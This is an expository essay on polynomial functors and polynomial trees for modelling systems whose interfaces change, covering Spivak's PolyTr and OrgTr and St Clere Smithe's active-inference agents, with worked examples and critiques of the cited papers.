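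$$\mathbf{PolyTr}(p,q) \cong \prod_i \sum_j \prod_e \sum_d \mathbf{PolyTr}(p_{i,d},\, q_{j,e}).$$

The product signs mean "for every" and the sum signs mean "choose". So for every output $i$ of $p$, we choose an output $j$ of $q$. Then for every input $e$ at $q$, we choose an input $d$ for $p$, and then a map between what comes next.

Spivak's example is a read-only client, which may log in and send queries but never writes. Its authenticated interface is $Ty^T + 1$. A map from the read-only protocol to the full one sends each message to the message of the same name and each reply back unchanged, and never uses "set". There are also maps from the full protocol to the read-only one, even though the read-only one has no way to write. One of them turns every "set" into "logout", which is allowed because "logout" has no replies to send back. A map therefore translates every message and reply,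 but the modeller still has to check that the translation is the one they intended.

An organ made of three stem cells shows why the wiring must change. With two concentration levels, the tensor of the three cells is $8y^{512}$, because there are $2^3$ combinations of outputs and $2^9$ combinations of readings on nine receptors. The organ's outside interface should always be $2y^2$, with one overall output and one signal from the environment. The first wiring combines the three outputs into one and turns the environment's signal into nine readings. If one cell then becomes a neuron, only seven receptors remain and the tensor is $8y^{128}$. The old wiring still produces nine readings, so the map has to supply a new wiring that produces seven.

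A tree can also represent a cell that divides. After division, its interface becomes the tensor of two cell interfaces, with two outputs and six receptors. In Org the number of boxes stayed fixed, but here one box can become the equivalent of two.

Even when no interface changes, **PolyTr** has more maps than **Poly**. **Poly** has two maps from $y$ to $2y$, one for each position of $2y$. **PolyTr** has a map from $\overline{y}$ to $\overline{2y}$ for every infinite sequence of these positions, because the position can change from round to round. In general, the maps from $\overline{y}$ to a tree are the complete behaviours that the tree allows.

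Writing out a separate wiring for every node would be tedious, so Spivak extends **Org** to a framework called **OrgTr**, whose arrows have states. An arrow from $p$ to $q$ consists of a set of states and a rule for every pair of nodes that $p$ and $q$ can reach together. The rule gives each state a wiring between the two current interfaces and a next state that depends on what passes through the wiring. Arrows compose as they do in **Org**. An arrow with only one state is a map in **PolyTr**.

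Org is the part of OrgTr where every tree is constant and every arrow uses the same rule at every node. The second condition is needed because OrgTr also allows an arrow between constant trees to use one rule in the first round and another in the second. Spivak proves that arrows compose to the same result in both frameworks, and that the ways of comparing two changing wirings are also the same.

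### An image generator that grows

The example that uses most of OrgTr comes from machine learning. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network, the generator, produces images, and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Tero Karras and colleagues published a training method in 2018 in which the generator starts with small, coarse images and moves on to larger ones. While the images have $N$ pixels, the generator outputs $N$ numbers and receives $N$ numbers as feedback, so its interface is in effect $\mathbb{R}^N y^{\mathbb{R}^N}$. For grey images, moving from 4 by 4 to 8 by 8 pixels raises $N$ from 16 to 64, a change of interface that no arrow in Org can represent.

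In Spivak's tree, the feedback determines when the networks grow. Large feedback means the generator is still learning at the current size, and the branch leads back to the same tree. Feedback below a threshold leads to a tree with the next size at its root. The discriminator receives its images through the same tree, so the two networks change size together. The composite takes in random numbers and outputs a single verdict. Both of these interfaces stay fixed while the interface between the networks grows.

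Karras and colleagues followed a fixed schedule. Growth in response to feedback might save work on sizes the generator already handles well, but Spivak calls the example speculative and has not implemented it. As defined, a single small feedback vector moves the generator to the next size permanently, so one lucky image could end a stage too early. The modeller could instead require several small vectors in a row by adding nodes that count them.

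The generator itself also grows less completely than its interface. An arrow in OrgTr has one set of states for the whole tree, so that set must have room from the start for every weight the largest network will need. The interface no longer has to be padded with unused inputs, but the states now include unused weights.

Spivak leaves finding dynamic categories and operads in OrgTr to future work. These would be the counterparts of the prediction market and gradient descent in Org.

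### Would one large polynomial do?

The sceptic who preferred padded interfaces can reply that the blinded eye needs no tree if the modeller lists every mode from the start. The interface is then $y^3 + 3y$, with four positions: healthy and open, healthy and shut, blind and open, and blind and shut. A system that stays in the blind positions after a flash does exactly what the tree requires.

But the large polynomial also allows systems that regain their sight. A remark about sums in Spivak's paper makes the difference precise by comparing the trees $\overline{p} + \overline{q}$ and $\overline{p + q}$, which both have the polynomial $p + q$ at the root. The first output commits a system on $\overline{p} + \overline{q}$ to $p$ or to $q$ for ever, whereas a system on $\overline{p + q}$ may switch between them in every round. When $p$ and $q$ are both $y$, the first tree allows two behaviours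 and the second allows uncountably many. The login protocol has the same problem, because a client on the sum of its two interfaces could send a query before logging in.

With the large polynomial, the engineer also has to make pointless decisions. There are 20 ways to wire the healthy eye, $y^3 + y$, to the socket, $y^2 + 1$, but 80 ways to wire the large polynomial, $y^3 + 3y$, to it. The extra wirings differ only in how they handle a blind eye before any flash has arrived.

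Maps make the comparison exact, as they did for the padded eyelid. One map goes from the eye's tree to the constant tree on $y^3 + 3y$, sending each position to its counterpart. A second map goes back, sending any position outside the current interface to one inside it. Going from the tree to the large polynomial and back changes nothing, so a modeller can store any system on the tree as a system on the large polynomial and recover it later. The opposite round trip turns an eye that had regained its sight into one that stays blind.

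So the sceptic is right that the tree allows no behaviour that the large polynomial lacks. Like dependent inputs, the tree is useful for what it rules out. The round trip fails for the stem cell because there is no map from an interface with positions to 0, but the modeller has good reason to avoid 0 anyway.

A tree still requires the modeller to specify every future interface in advance, even if a short rule generates them. It can describe how an organism gains a prosthetic limb only if the modeller has already provided a branch for that limb.

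**PolyTr** has general products, although Spivak states that it doesn't. A product of trees $p$ and $q$ is a tree such that a map into it, from any tree $r$, amounts to a map from $r$ to $p$ together with a map from $r$ to $q$. Spivak's reason is that an input on $p$'s side moves $r$ to a new interface, about which the map from $r$ to $q$ contains no information. This rules out a product in which both sides continue after the first input, but the definition of maps permits one in which only the side that received the input continues. A map from $r$ into that tree chooses an output on each side and then handles the inputs on each side separately, so it splits exactly into a map to $p$ and a map to $q$. Such a product doesn't keep two evolving interfaces available at once. The environment's first input determines which side continues, whereas in a sum the system's first output does.

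### What session types already covered

Spivak points out that the login example is close to session types, an earlier way to describe changing interfaces that goes back to work by Kohei Honda in 1993. A session type specifies which messages may pass along a channel and in what order, so that a compiler can check the programs at both ends.

*Session Coalgebras* (Keizer, Basold and Pérez, 2020) describes a server that multiplies integers, negates truth values or quits. The example can be translated into a polynomial tree for the client. A session type treats each message separately, but each round on a polynomial tree has an output followed by an input. A message with no reply is therefore followed by a tick, an input with only one possible value. The tree starts at $2y + 1$, where the client chooses to multiply, negate or quit. "Multiply" leads to $\mathbb{Z}y$, where the client sends the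 first number, and then to $\mathbb{Z}y^{\mathbb{Z}}$, where it sends the second and receives the product. "Negate" leads to $2y^2$, where the client sends a truth value and receives its negation. After multiplying or negating, the client returns to the start.

Keizer and colleagues had already treated protocols as states of a coalgebra, and they compare protocols much as Spivak does. For example, a client that multiplies once and does nothing else can follow the full protocol. In their account, one program can also send another the end of a channel, together with the protocol that the receiver must follow on it. Spivak's trees lack this kind of message, since a message on a polynomial tree is only an element of a set.

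In ordinary session types, a label such as "multiply" can determine the next step, but the number sent cannot. Value-dependent session types, which *Message-Observing Sessions* (2024) credits to Toninho, Caires and others in 2011, remove this restriction. *Dependent Session Types for Verified Concurrent Programming* (Fu, Xi and Das, 2025) describes a language with such types and a prototype compiler for it. In one of its protocols, one side sends a number $n$ and the other must reply with a string of exactly $n$ bytes. The single polynomial $\sum_{n} y^{256^n}$ can express this rule.

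Polynomial trees cannot express another of their examples. An ordinary session type for a queue lists the operations "insert" and "delete", but a stack satisfies it too, and so does a server that always reports an empty queue. Fu and colleagues write the current list of items into the type, so the server must answer a deletion with the item at the front. If there are $k$ kinds of item, a nonempty queue and a nonempty stack both have the interface $(k+1)y$, because each of the $k$ insertions and the one deletion has exactly one correct reply. When empty, both have the interface $ky + 1$, if a deletion then ends the session. The polynomials record how many replies are correct but not which item comes back, so the queue and the stack have the same tree. The modeller has to label the directions to tell them apart.

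### Indexed containers

The closest ancestor of the polynomial tree is the indexed container, also known as an interaction system. It consists of a set of states, a set of moves for each state, a set of replies to each move, and a next state for each move and reply. *Representing Continuous Functions between Greatest Fixed Points of Indexed Containers* (Hyvernat, 2019) traces the structure to Petersson and Synek, some thirty years earlier. *Interactive Programs and Weakly Final Coalgebras in Dependent Type Theory (Extended Version)* (Setzer and Hancock, 2005) used it for programs whose interface "changes over time, and depends on the history of interactions".

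*Interaction Systems and Linear Logic* (Hyvernat, 2009) gives a small example, a stack of truth values. The stack always accepts a command to add "true" or "false", but it accepts a command to remove the top value only if there is one. The only reply to each command is an acknowledgement, so the interface is the polynomial $2y$ when the stack is empty and $3y$ otherwise.

Apart from limits on the sizes of sets, an indexed container is a coalgebra for $u \triangleleft u$. It gives each state a polynomial, with moves as positions and replies as directions, and gives a next state for each move and reply to it. Hyvernat notes an equivalent description in which each state has a family of families of states, and $u \triangleleft u$ encodes such families of families. Each state of an indexed container therefore unfolds into a polynomial tree, and every polynomial tree arises this way.

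Much of the surrounding algebra also existed in 2009. Hyvernat's tensor runs two systems in lockstep, and the moves of the internal hom are one-step translations from one system to the other. The maps are simulations, which match states of one system with states of the other. Whenever two states match, every move in the first system must have a counterpart in the second, and every reply to that counterpart must have a counterpart in the first, such that the next states match again. Spivak's formula has the same alternation of "for every" and "choose".

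However, a simulation records only that suitable counterparts exist. The small eye $y^2 + y$ has ten maps to the socket $y^2 + 1$, but if we treat both as one-state interaction systems, there is only one non-empty simulation between them. An engineer needs to know which of the ten wirings to build, and **PolyTr** keeps that information. When Hyvernat wrote about extending containers to several states, the right notion of map between them was still under discussion.

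In *Container Morphisms for Composable Interactive Systems*, Videla (2024) treats containers as program interfaces and chains them to describe sessions, using a to-do application as the example. A client can choose its second request after seeing the first reply, but that reply cannot change which requests are available, as it can in a polynomial tree.

Spivak's paper cites Honda but none of the work on indexed containers. Its objects are largely familiar from both traditions, and most of what it adds is in the arrows. The arrows specify a definite wiring for every round, can carry states that learn from what passes through, and include the changing wirings of Org as a special case.

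## How have polynomial interfaces been used to model agents that hold beliefs and act?

The systems described so far have states, but those states are not beliefs. A flash changes the blinking eye's state and shuts its lid, but the eye holds no belief about how bright the world is. *Polynomial Life* (St Clere Smithe, presented at a conference in 2021 and published in 2022) places a probabilistic model behind the interface, so that an agent can predict its own body and signals, act on the predictions and then correct them.

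### Acting as a change of shape

On this reading, a position is a shape the body can take, and the directions at that position are the signals that can reach the body in that shape. The example in the paper is the hedgehog that rolls into a ball. Suppose an unrolled hedgehog can feel nothing, a prod on its spines or a prod on its belly, and a rolled one can feel only the first two. Its interface is then

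$$y^3 + y^2.$$

In the slides for the talk *Polynomial Life and the Structure of Adaptive Systems* (2021), St Clere Smithe treats action as a change of shape, asking "What more is action than a change in configuration?" An agent acts on something else by coupling to it and then changing the shape of the pair, as a hand does with a piece of chalk.

### The agent's loop

Active inference gives an agent a generative model, which has two parts. The prior holds the agent's initial odds for each state of the world. The second part, a stochastic channel, gives the odds of what the agent will meet in each of those states. In *Polynomial Life* the channel predicts a shape together with a signal available in that shape. The hedgehog has $3 + 2 = 5$ such pairs, which make up its sensorium. Its model might look like this, with made-up numbers:

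| Shape and signal | Odds if there is no fox | Odds if there is a fox |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolled, nothing | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Unrolled, prod on spines | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Unrolled, prod on belly | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Rolled, nothing | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Rolled, prod on spines | 0.02 | 0.54 |

The hedgehog starts with a belief of 0.2 that a fox is near. One round then goes as follows:

1. It predicts its own shape. The probability of being rolled up is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$.
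2. It draws a shape at random with those odds and takes it. Suppose it rolls up.
3. The world sends one of the two signals available to a rolled hedgehog. Suppose it is a prod.
4. It updates by Bayes' rule. A fox now has weight $0.2 \times 0.54 = 0.108$ and no fox has $0.8 \times 0.02 = 0.016$, so its belief in a fox rises to 0.87.

In the next round it predicts that it will be rolled up with probability 0.80, so it will probably stay that way.

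Because of this loop, the hedgehog's belief in a fox can rise after it rolls up at random, even though the random choice gives no information about foxes. Suppose it rolls up by chance and then feels nothing. A rolled hedgehog feels nothing 80 percent of the time without a fox and 40 percent of the time with one, so that evidence alone would lower its belief in a fox from 0.2 to 0.11. But the model predicts shapes as well as signals, so Bayes' rule also counts being rolled up as evidence, and the belief rises to 0.53.

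A modeller can prevent this by taking the shape as given and updating only on the signal. The definitions in *Polynomial Life* do not separate shape from signal, because the model's predictions cover the whole sensorium.

### How a belief can work as a goal

Exact Bayesian updating is often too slow to compute, so active inference uses a quantity called free energy to score approximate beliefs. For a belief $q$ about the state $x$ of the world, a prior $\pi$ and a signal $s$, it is

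$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[-\log p(s \mid x)\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q, \pi).$$

The first term is large when the belief predicts the signal badly. The second measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. An agent can lower the total by changing its belief, which is perception, or by acting to receive a different signal.

Which of these pays better depends on how confident the prior is. Consider a lizard whose prior for the temperature centres on 30 degrees, lying on a rock where its skin reads 40. If both the prior and the sensor's error follow a bell curve, the part of the free energy that matters here is

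$$E(x) = \frac{(s - x)^2}{2v} + \frac{(x - 30)^2}{2w},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the sensor and $w$ the variance of the prior. A small $w$ means a confident prior. With $v = 1$, the lizard does best with these beliefs:

| Prior variance | Best belief about the temperature | Mismatch left over |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 39 | 5 |
| 1/9 | 31 | 45 |

The unsure lizard concludes that the rock is hot, which leaves little mismatch between its belief and what its skin senses. The confident lizard still believes the temperature is about right, so a large mismatch remains. Moving to a spot that reads 30 would reduce that mismatch to zero, so the confident lizard gains nine times as much from moving as the unsure one does.

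In *Polynomial Life*, an agent's goal is a belief about the world that it holds so firmly that making the belief true is easier than giving it up. In the slides, St Clere Smithe also defines a separate category of "games with goals", in which every model comes with its prior.

*Polynomial Life* warns against too much confidence, because an agent with a zero-variance prior would never change its beliefs, so its actions would no longer depend on the state of the world. In the loop, the agent draws its next shape from its predictions, and signals can alter those predictions only by altering its beliefs.

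For decision problems with a fixed number of steps, other researchers had shown informally that active inference can find the best policy, but only by encoding each policy's expected losses in the prior. *Polynomial Life* objects that this is a lot of information to put into "an unstructured distribution over numbers".

### Homeostasis

The lizard illustrates the paper's first biological sketch, which concerns homeostasis, the way a living thing keeps a quantity such as temperature or blood acidity within bounds. The sketch assumes that the quantity is among the agent's signals, that the agent can sample different values by changing its configuration, and that the prior is confident and centred on the acceptable range. The paper then calls it "straightforward to show" that an agent which minimises free energy will try to stay in that range, but gives no proof or simulation. The slides list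 the same assumptions beside the words "Full workings to follow soon!"

The lizard calculation supports only part of the claim. It shows that a cooler spot would reduce the mismatch, but the lizard also has to find one, so its model must correctly link certain configurations to cooler readings. A lizard that has learned that shade is cool will keep heading for the shade in a greenhouse where the shaded corner is the hottest. Its confident prior would make this worse, because the lizard would discount the readings that could correct the mistake.

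The homeostasis example also does not need a changing interface. The lizard has the same thermometer in the sun and in the shade, so the monomial $Py^T$ describes its interface, where $P$ is the set of places and $T$ is the set of temperatures. The paper uses the eyelid and the hedgehog to motivate polynomials, but in the homeostasis example the signals may be the same in every configuration.

### Cells that arrange themselves

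The second sketch models morphogenesis, the process by which an organism takes its form. Each cell plays its own game of homeostasis, in which it tries to hold steady the local concentration of a signalling molecule. That concentration depends on where the other cells are, and a map of polynomials records this dependence. Each cell's prior encodes the concentration it would sense in its proper place. According to the sketch, the cells move into the target pattern as they reduce their free energy.

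Three cells are enough to test the idea by hand. Suppose the concentration at each cell is the sum of one over its distance to each of the others. Cell A expects a concentration of 2, while B and C each expect 1.5. This gives three equations:

$$\frac{1}{AB} + \frac{1}{AC} = 2, \qquad \frac{1}{AB} + \frac{1}{BC} = \frac32, \qquad \frac{1}{AC} + \frac{1}{BC} = \frac32.$$

The cells satisfy all three priors only when $AB = AC = 1$ and $BC = 2$, which puts them in a line with A in the middle. No cell represents the line or the other cells' positions. If all three cells instead expected 1.5, they would form an equilateral triangle with sides of 4/3. The pattern therefore comes from the priors, and the modeller has to supply a different one for each role.

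The method does not extend automatically to larger groups. Fixing the shape of four points in a plane takes five numbers, but four cells sense only four concentrations, so in general many arrangements would satisfy the same priors. More kinds of molecule would narrow the possibilities. Even where a single pattern fits, the cells might not reach it, because each one lowers its own free energy while the others are moving. *Polynomial Life* does not prove that such a group settles into a stable arrangement.

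This sketch uses more of **Poly** than the lizard does. Each cell could have the fixed interface $Py^C$, where $C$ is the set of concentrations, but the map

$$Py^C \otimes Py^C \otimes Py^C \to y$$

works out what each cell senses from the positions of all three. The connections vary as the cells move, although no cell gains or loses a signal.

### "Maintain my morphology"

Biologists call a living thing's ability to keep remaking itself autopoiesis, which is a stronger form of staying alive than holding one quantity steady. The natural goal for an agent with this ability would be "maintain my morphology". *Polynomial Life* says that this goal appears to refer to itself, and that the most elegant way to write it into a prior "is not immediately clear".

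A simpler difficulty is that a system on a fixed polynomial can't fail at the goal of keeping its morphology. An agent's morphology is its set $p(1)$ of positions, and such a system always shows some position in that set. The goal has content only if the modeller represents what losing the morphology would be.

One option in the paper is to have the agent avoid a configuration that represents dissolution. For the hedgehog, this adds a third term, giving $y^3 + y^2 + 1$. The prior then has to make dissolution very unlikely. But an agent that acts by sampling its own predictions will sometimes act on unlikely ones. If it gives dissolution a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each step, it has about a 63 percent chance of dissolving itself within 1,000 steps. To prevent this, the agent would need some rule that forbids the choice.

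Polynomial trees came later and offer another option, because a branch can lead to an interface with fewer positions. The prior would then have to cover the agent's possible future interfaces as well as the states of its surroundings.

In the paper, an active inference doctrine is a rule that turns a model into a running system. One would also like to start with a system that seems to maintain itself and recover the model it appears to act on. In the slides, St Clere Smithe proposes that these two directions form an adjunction, a precise kind of best match between two constructions, but adds that the proof is still missing. The 2022 thesis still presents the adjunction as a conjecture. If proved, it would give exact content to the free energy principle, which holds that any adaptive system can be described as performing active inference.

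### A place as well as a shape

In the homeostasis sketch, the configuration has to represent both a creature's location and its shape, although a hedgehog can walk from the lawn to its burrow without changing shape. *Polynomial Life* separates the two by nesting one polynomial inside another. The outer polynomial describes the surroundings, with places as its positions, and the inner one describes the creature.

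Two functions link the creature to its surroundings. One sends each configuration of the creature to the place where it occurs. The other sends each signal the creature can receive to a signal in the surroundings. The functions must agree, so a signal that reaches the creature on the lawn has to correspond to a signal available there.

For example, suppose the surroundings consist of a lawn, with the signals day and night, and a burrow, with the single signal tick. The outer polynomial is then $y^2 + y$. The creature is an eye that can be open or shut in either place, which gives it four configurations. On the lawn, the open eye's light signal corresponds to day and its dark signal to night. In the burrow, the eye receives one signal whether it is open or shut.

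The shut eye on the lawn should receive the same single tick by day and by night, but the definition sends each inner signal to just one outer signal. If the tick corresponds to day, the shut eye has no signal for night, and vice versa. To cover both, the modeller has to give the shut eye two ticks and write rules that treat them alike. This changes the eye's polynomial from $y^2 + 3y$ to $2y^2 + 2y$ and brings back the unused inputs of the padded eyelid. The definition suits a creature that can always tell the outer signals apart, which a creature with shut eyes cannot do.

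Systems can be nested repeatedly, and the slides mention bacteria in the gut and creatures on the Earth within the solar system. The paper leaves the structure of repeated nesting to future work. It notes that its categories of behaviours and models extend to the nested case, but it does not develop active inference there. So the two sketches that involve movement, homeostasis and morphogenesis, do not use the construction meant to give a system a place.

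In the paper's last example, navigation, a confident prior at some location makes the agent head there and learn the layout on the way, while a weaker prior lets it explore. The paper suggests that the "space" might even consist of propositions, in which case the agent would search for a path to a target proposition, and that path would be a proof. The paper does not work through an example of such a search.

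### How much of the worked mathematics uses changing interfaces

*Polynomial Life* defines models and open Markov processes for every polynomial, including the hedgehog's interface. Its detailed constructions are less general.

Most of the detail concerns predictive coding, a theory of the brain in which each layer of neurons predicts the activity of the layer below and receives back the error. To connect the layers, *Polynomial Life* uses hierarchical systems, which turn any system on a monomial $Xy^A$ into a system on another monomial $Yy^B$. *Open Dynamical Systems as Coalgebras for Polynomial Functors* does something similar. There a layer joins the interfaces

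$$\mathcal{P}A\,y^S \quad\text{and}\quad By^T,$$

where $\mathcal{P}A$ is the set of probability distributions on $A$. Both interfaces are monomials, so the layer sends and receives the same kinds of signal at all times. This is reasonable for a layer deep in the cortex. It doesn't describe what happens to the lowest layer when the eyelid closes.

In a separate paper on hierarchical inference systems, St Clere Smithe (2022) constructs two doctrines from computational neuroscience, Laplace and Hebb-Laplace. The Laplace doctrine produces dynamical systems that improve their beliefs under models with Gaussian uncertainty.

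The Laplace doctrine moves a belief a small step at a time in the direction that reduces the mismatch:

$$x \mapsto x - \lambda \frac{\partial E}{\partial x}.$$

With a step size $\lambda$ of 0.05, the confident lizard on its hot rock updates its belief from 30 to 30.5, then 30.75, then 30.875, approaching 31. The rule uses only two errors, the gap between the reading and the belief and the gap between the belief and the prior, so neuroscientists find it a plausible description of a neural circuit.

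The Hebb-Laplace doctrine also adjusts the weights the system uses to turn beliefs into predictions. The update rule printed in St Clere Smithe's thesis has a sign error. For a prediction $\theta h(x)$ with weight $\theta$, it subtracts the step for $\theta$ instead of adding it. If the weight is 1, $h(x)$ is 2 and the reading is 3, the prediction of 2 is too low, but the printed rule lowers the weight, which lowers the prediction further.

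*Polynomial Life* states that the Laplace doctrine extends from perception to action on any polynomial, and sketches the proof in two sentences. The hedgehog exposes a gap in this claim, because the doctrine assumes Gaussian distributions over a finite-dimensional space of numbers. Suppose an unrolled hedgehog receives two real numbers, one from its spines and one from its belly, and a rolled one receives only the first. Its sensorium then consists of a plane and a separate line, and no single Gaussian covers both. A doctrine for the hedgehog would need a model that first predicts its shape, rolled or unrolled, and then uses a different distribution for each.

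Combining agents raises another problem. In the paper's example, a corporation's model of the world should follow from its employees' models and the map that connects them. The slides call this step "slightly intricate", and the paper gives no formula for it. The step is difficult because a map sends positions outward but signals inward, while a prediction about the outer interface needs signals to go outward too. For example, when the eye in the always-live socket from earlier is shut, both bright and dim arrive as a tick. The eye's model can predict the tick perfectly, but a model for the socket also needs the odds of bright and dim, which the eye's model doesn't contain. At the end of the talk, St Clere Smithe lists the internal model and the goals of such a composite among the open questions.

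The 2022 thesis is the fullest account of this work. It covers open systems on general polynomials, but the neural circuits in its chapter on predictive coding connect fixed spaces of numbers, so the inputs a circuit can receive never depend on its state. St Clere Smithe calls the thesis's doctrines "inherently perceptual" and lists action as a future direction. The thesis describes *Polynomial Life* as earlier "work-in-progress".

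The thesis also describes the change that action would require. At present the channel runs from hidden causes to sense data. One way to add action is to have it predict a sense datum and an action together, from two fixed sets $S$ and $A$. St Clere Smithe expects the right form to be a channel from the space $X$ of causes,

$$X \to \sum_{a \in A} S[a],$$

in which the set $S[a]$ of possible signals depends on the action $a$. The hedgehog's table is a channel of this form, with two causes, two actions and five outcomes.

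## Can the mathematics describe an agent that chooses to change its own interface?

A person who gets on a bicycle changes both what she can do and what she can sense. She can now pedal, steer and brake instead of walking or sidestepping, and she feels the road through the handlebars. She also chose to make this change, perhaps because riding is faster. St Clere Smithe's *Structured Active Inference* (2024) opens with the problem of modelling such a person. Classical active inference fixes her possible actions and observations in advance, so the paper builds the agent's model on a polynomial interface instead. It also proposes "meta-agents", which would use active inference to change their own structure.

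### A model and its controller

In structured active inference, a generative model is a system on a polynomial $p$ with a state set $S$ and random updates, like the dazzled eye that reopens half the time.

The model stands in for the world. Its outputs are therefore the agent's observations and its inputs are the agent's actions, whereas the positions of the eye were its own postures. Suppose the cyclist can observe that she is standing or that she is riding. When standing she can walk or mount, and when riding she can pedal, brake or dismount. Her model has the interface

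$$y^2 + y^3.$$

A plan has to respect these limits. If she starts on foot, "mount, pedal, dismount" is a plan but "pedal, mount" is not.

The controller chooses the actions. Its interface is the internal hom $[p,y]$, whose positions are the sections of $p$. Each section picks one allowed action for every observation, so the cyclist has $2 \times 3 = 6$ of them. The directions at each section are the two observations:

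$$[y^2 + y^3,\; y] = 6y^2.$$

This interface is a monomial for every $p$, because a controller always outputs a complete rule for responding to observations and always receives an observation. The limits on action now reduce the number of rules. There are six, but there would be 25 if all five actions were available both on foot and on the bicycle.

Each state of the controller is a belief, meaning a probability distribution over $S$. When an observation arrives, the controller moves to a new belief. Connecting the controller to the model gives a closed system, which the agent can run to imagine what would happen. The real world is a separate system, and the controller can connect to it in the same way if the world's interface is also $p$.

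St Clere Smithe defines an agent as this pair of a model and a controller. He explains in the surrounding text that the controller should infer the state of the world and choose actions that minimise expected free energy, but the definition requires neither. A model paired with a controller that never changes its belief and brakes whenever it can is also an agent under this definition.

Only the update can be random, as in an open Markov process, so to model uncertain observations the paper suggests storing the observation in the state and drawing the next one during the update. As printed, the rule draws the next observation according to the state before the action, so a cyclist who mounts would expect to find herself still standing for one more step. Drawing the new state first, and then an observation that fits it, removes the delay.

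### Agents that manage agents

Two people riding a tandem are two agents who look like one from the roadside. Suppose the front rider steers and has the interface $By^C$, with observations $B$ and steering moves $C$. The back rider pedals and has the interface $Dy^E$, and the tandem has the interface $Oy^A$. St Clere Smithe defines a "manager", which joins the riders into a single agent on this outer interface.

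A manager also has a model and a controller, and signals flow through them in opposite directions. In the model, the manager combines the riders' predicted observations into one prediction for the whole tandem, and splits the tandem's action into a steering move and a pedal stroke for the riders. In the controller, the manager turns the tandem's observation into an observation for each rider, and combines the riders' chosen moves into one action. The model and the controller are each a changing wiring of the kind Org describes, except that the model's updates can be random.

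The paper says the rules of its construction supply everything needed to nest such agents to any depth, but the rule for beliefs has a gap. The definition requires a controller's states to be all the probability distributions over its model's states. When two agents compose, the composite model's states are pairs, so the controller needs every joint distribution over those pairs. Instead, it has only pairs of separate distributions. Suppose the manager keeps track of whether the road is icy, and the front rider keeps track of whether the brakes work. A joint belief about these two yes-or-no questions takes three numbers, but two separate beliefs supply only two, so the composite cannot record that the brakes tend to fail on ice. The composite therefore doesn't meet the paper's definition of an agent. A looser definition would solve this by allowing any set of controller states, together with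 a function that assigns a belief to each state.

The manager's interfaces stay fixed as well. It can change how it combines the riders' moves, but it can't take on a third rider or give the front rider a bell.

### Meta-agents

To describe an agent that changes its structure, St Clere Smithe first collects all interfaces and the models on them into one category. An object of this category is a triple $(p, S, \vartheta)$, where $\vartheta$ gives the model's outputs and updates. An arrow is a change of structure, made up of a map of polynomials $p \to p'$ and a compatible map from the old model to the new one.

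The meta-agent's interface has these changes as its directions:

$$\sum_{(p,S,\vartheta)} p(1)\, y^{\{\text{changes out of } (p,S,\vartheta)\}}.$$

A position of the interface is a structure together with an observation that the structure allows, and an action replaces the structure with another. St Clere Smithe writes that "one might imagine" an agent with this interface seeking the structure that best explains its observations. The paper defines the interface but proves nothing about how the agent would behave, and includes no worked example or simulation.

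One difficulty can arise when an agent gains a sensor. Suppose a fair coin is tossed at every step and the agent cannot see it. The model has one state, one observation ("nothing") and one action ("wait"), so its interface is $y$. With a perfect sensor, the interface becomes $2y$ and the model has two states, heads and tails, each followed by heads or tails with equal probability.

Removing the sensor is a change of structure in the paper's sense. There is one map from $2y$ to $y$, and the matching map of models discards which side of the coin is up. Adding the sensor would require a map from $y$ to $2y$, which has to fix one reading permanently, say heads. The old model's only state must then match a state that shows heads now and is certain to show heads at every later step. The new model has no such state, so adding the sensor is not among the meta-agent's actions.

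This argument assumes that maps of models preserve outputs. The condition stated in the paper mentions only updates, but when directions vary, it makes sense only if matched states allow the same actions, and preserving outputs is the usual way to ensure this. A modeller can avoid the problem by adding a third state to the new model, in which the sensor is stuck on heads, so that the old model can be mapped into the new one. Still, the theory makes it easier for an agent to lose a sense than to gain one, which is awkward for a theory meant to cover changes like getting on a bicycle.

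The other difficulty is that the sum runs over every model on every interface, which is too many for a set. The modeller therefore has to limit the sizes allowed, as Spivak does with the universe polynomial, and the meta-agent's own interface then falls outside the limit. If its set of positions had an allowed size $\kappa$, then $2^\kappa$ would also be allowed, because Spivak's universes are closed under products. The sum would then include an interface with $2^\kappa$ positions, which is more than the $\kappa$ positions the whole sum is supposed to have. So a meta-agent can redesign a smaller agent, or a smaller part of itself, but its options never include the interface it uses to do the redesigning.

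*Structured Active Inference* is an extended abstract, and the full account promised in it has not appeared among St Clere Smithe's later papers. The most recent of these, *AutoBayes* (Smithe and Perin, 2025), is about building probabilistic models from parts and training each part locally. One reader who prepared notes for an August 2024 discussion of *Structured Active Inference* liked the use of polynomials to list several contexts together, but complained that no particular example motivated the framework.

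### Installing a sensor

For that example, suppose an agent must guess how a fair coin has landed and earns 1 if it is right. Before guessing, it may pay 0.2 to install a sensor that reads the coin correctly 90 percent of the time. We can write this as a polynomial tree by again treating positions as the agent's own outputs.

At first the agent can install the sensor, guess heads or guess tails. Installing brings a tick, and a guess ends the problem, so the interface is $y + 2$. After installation the agent waits for one of two readings, which gives $y^2$. It then guesses, with the interface 2. The interfaces along the installing branch are

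$$y + 2 \;\longrightarrow\; y^2 \;\longrightarrow\; 2.$$

In the tree, the sensor has two possible readings, the agent gets one only if it installs the sensor, and it can't install the sensor after guessing. The tree also determines the agent's possible complete behaviours. The agent can immediately make one of two guesses, or it can install the sensor and then choose a guess for each reading, which can be done in $2^2 = 4$ ways.

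| Behaviour | Average reward, less cost |
|---|---|
| Guess heads at once | 0.5 |
| Guess tails at once | 0.5 |
| Install, then guess what the sensor reads | 0.7 |
| Install, then guess heads regardless | 0.3 |
| Install, then guess tails regardless | 0.3 |
| Install, then guess the opposite of the reading | −0.1 |

The tree supplies only the left-hand column. The numbers on the right depend on the odds of the coin, the accuracy of the sensor, the reward and the cost, none of which appears in a polynomial, so the tree stays the same when they change. At a cost of 0.4, installing the sensor is worth the same as guessing without it. If the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the break-even cost falls to 0.2. If it lands heads more than 90 percent of the time, the sensor is worthless, because the agent should guess heads whatever the sensor reads.

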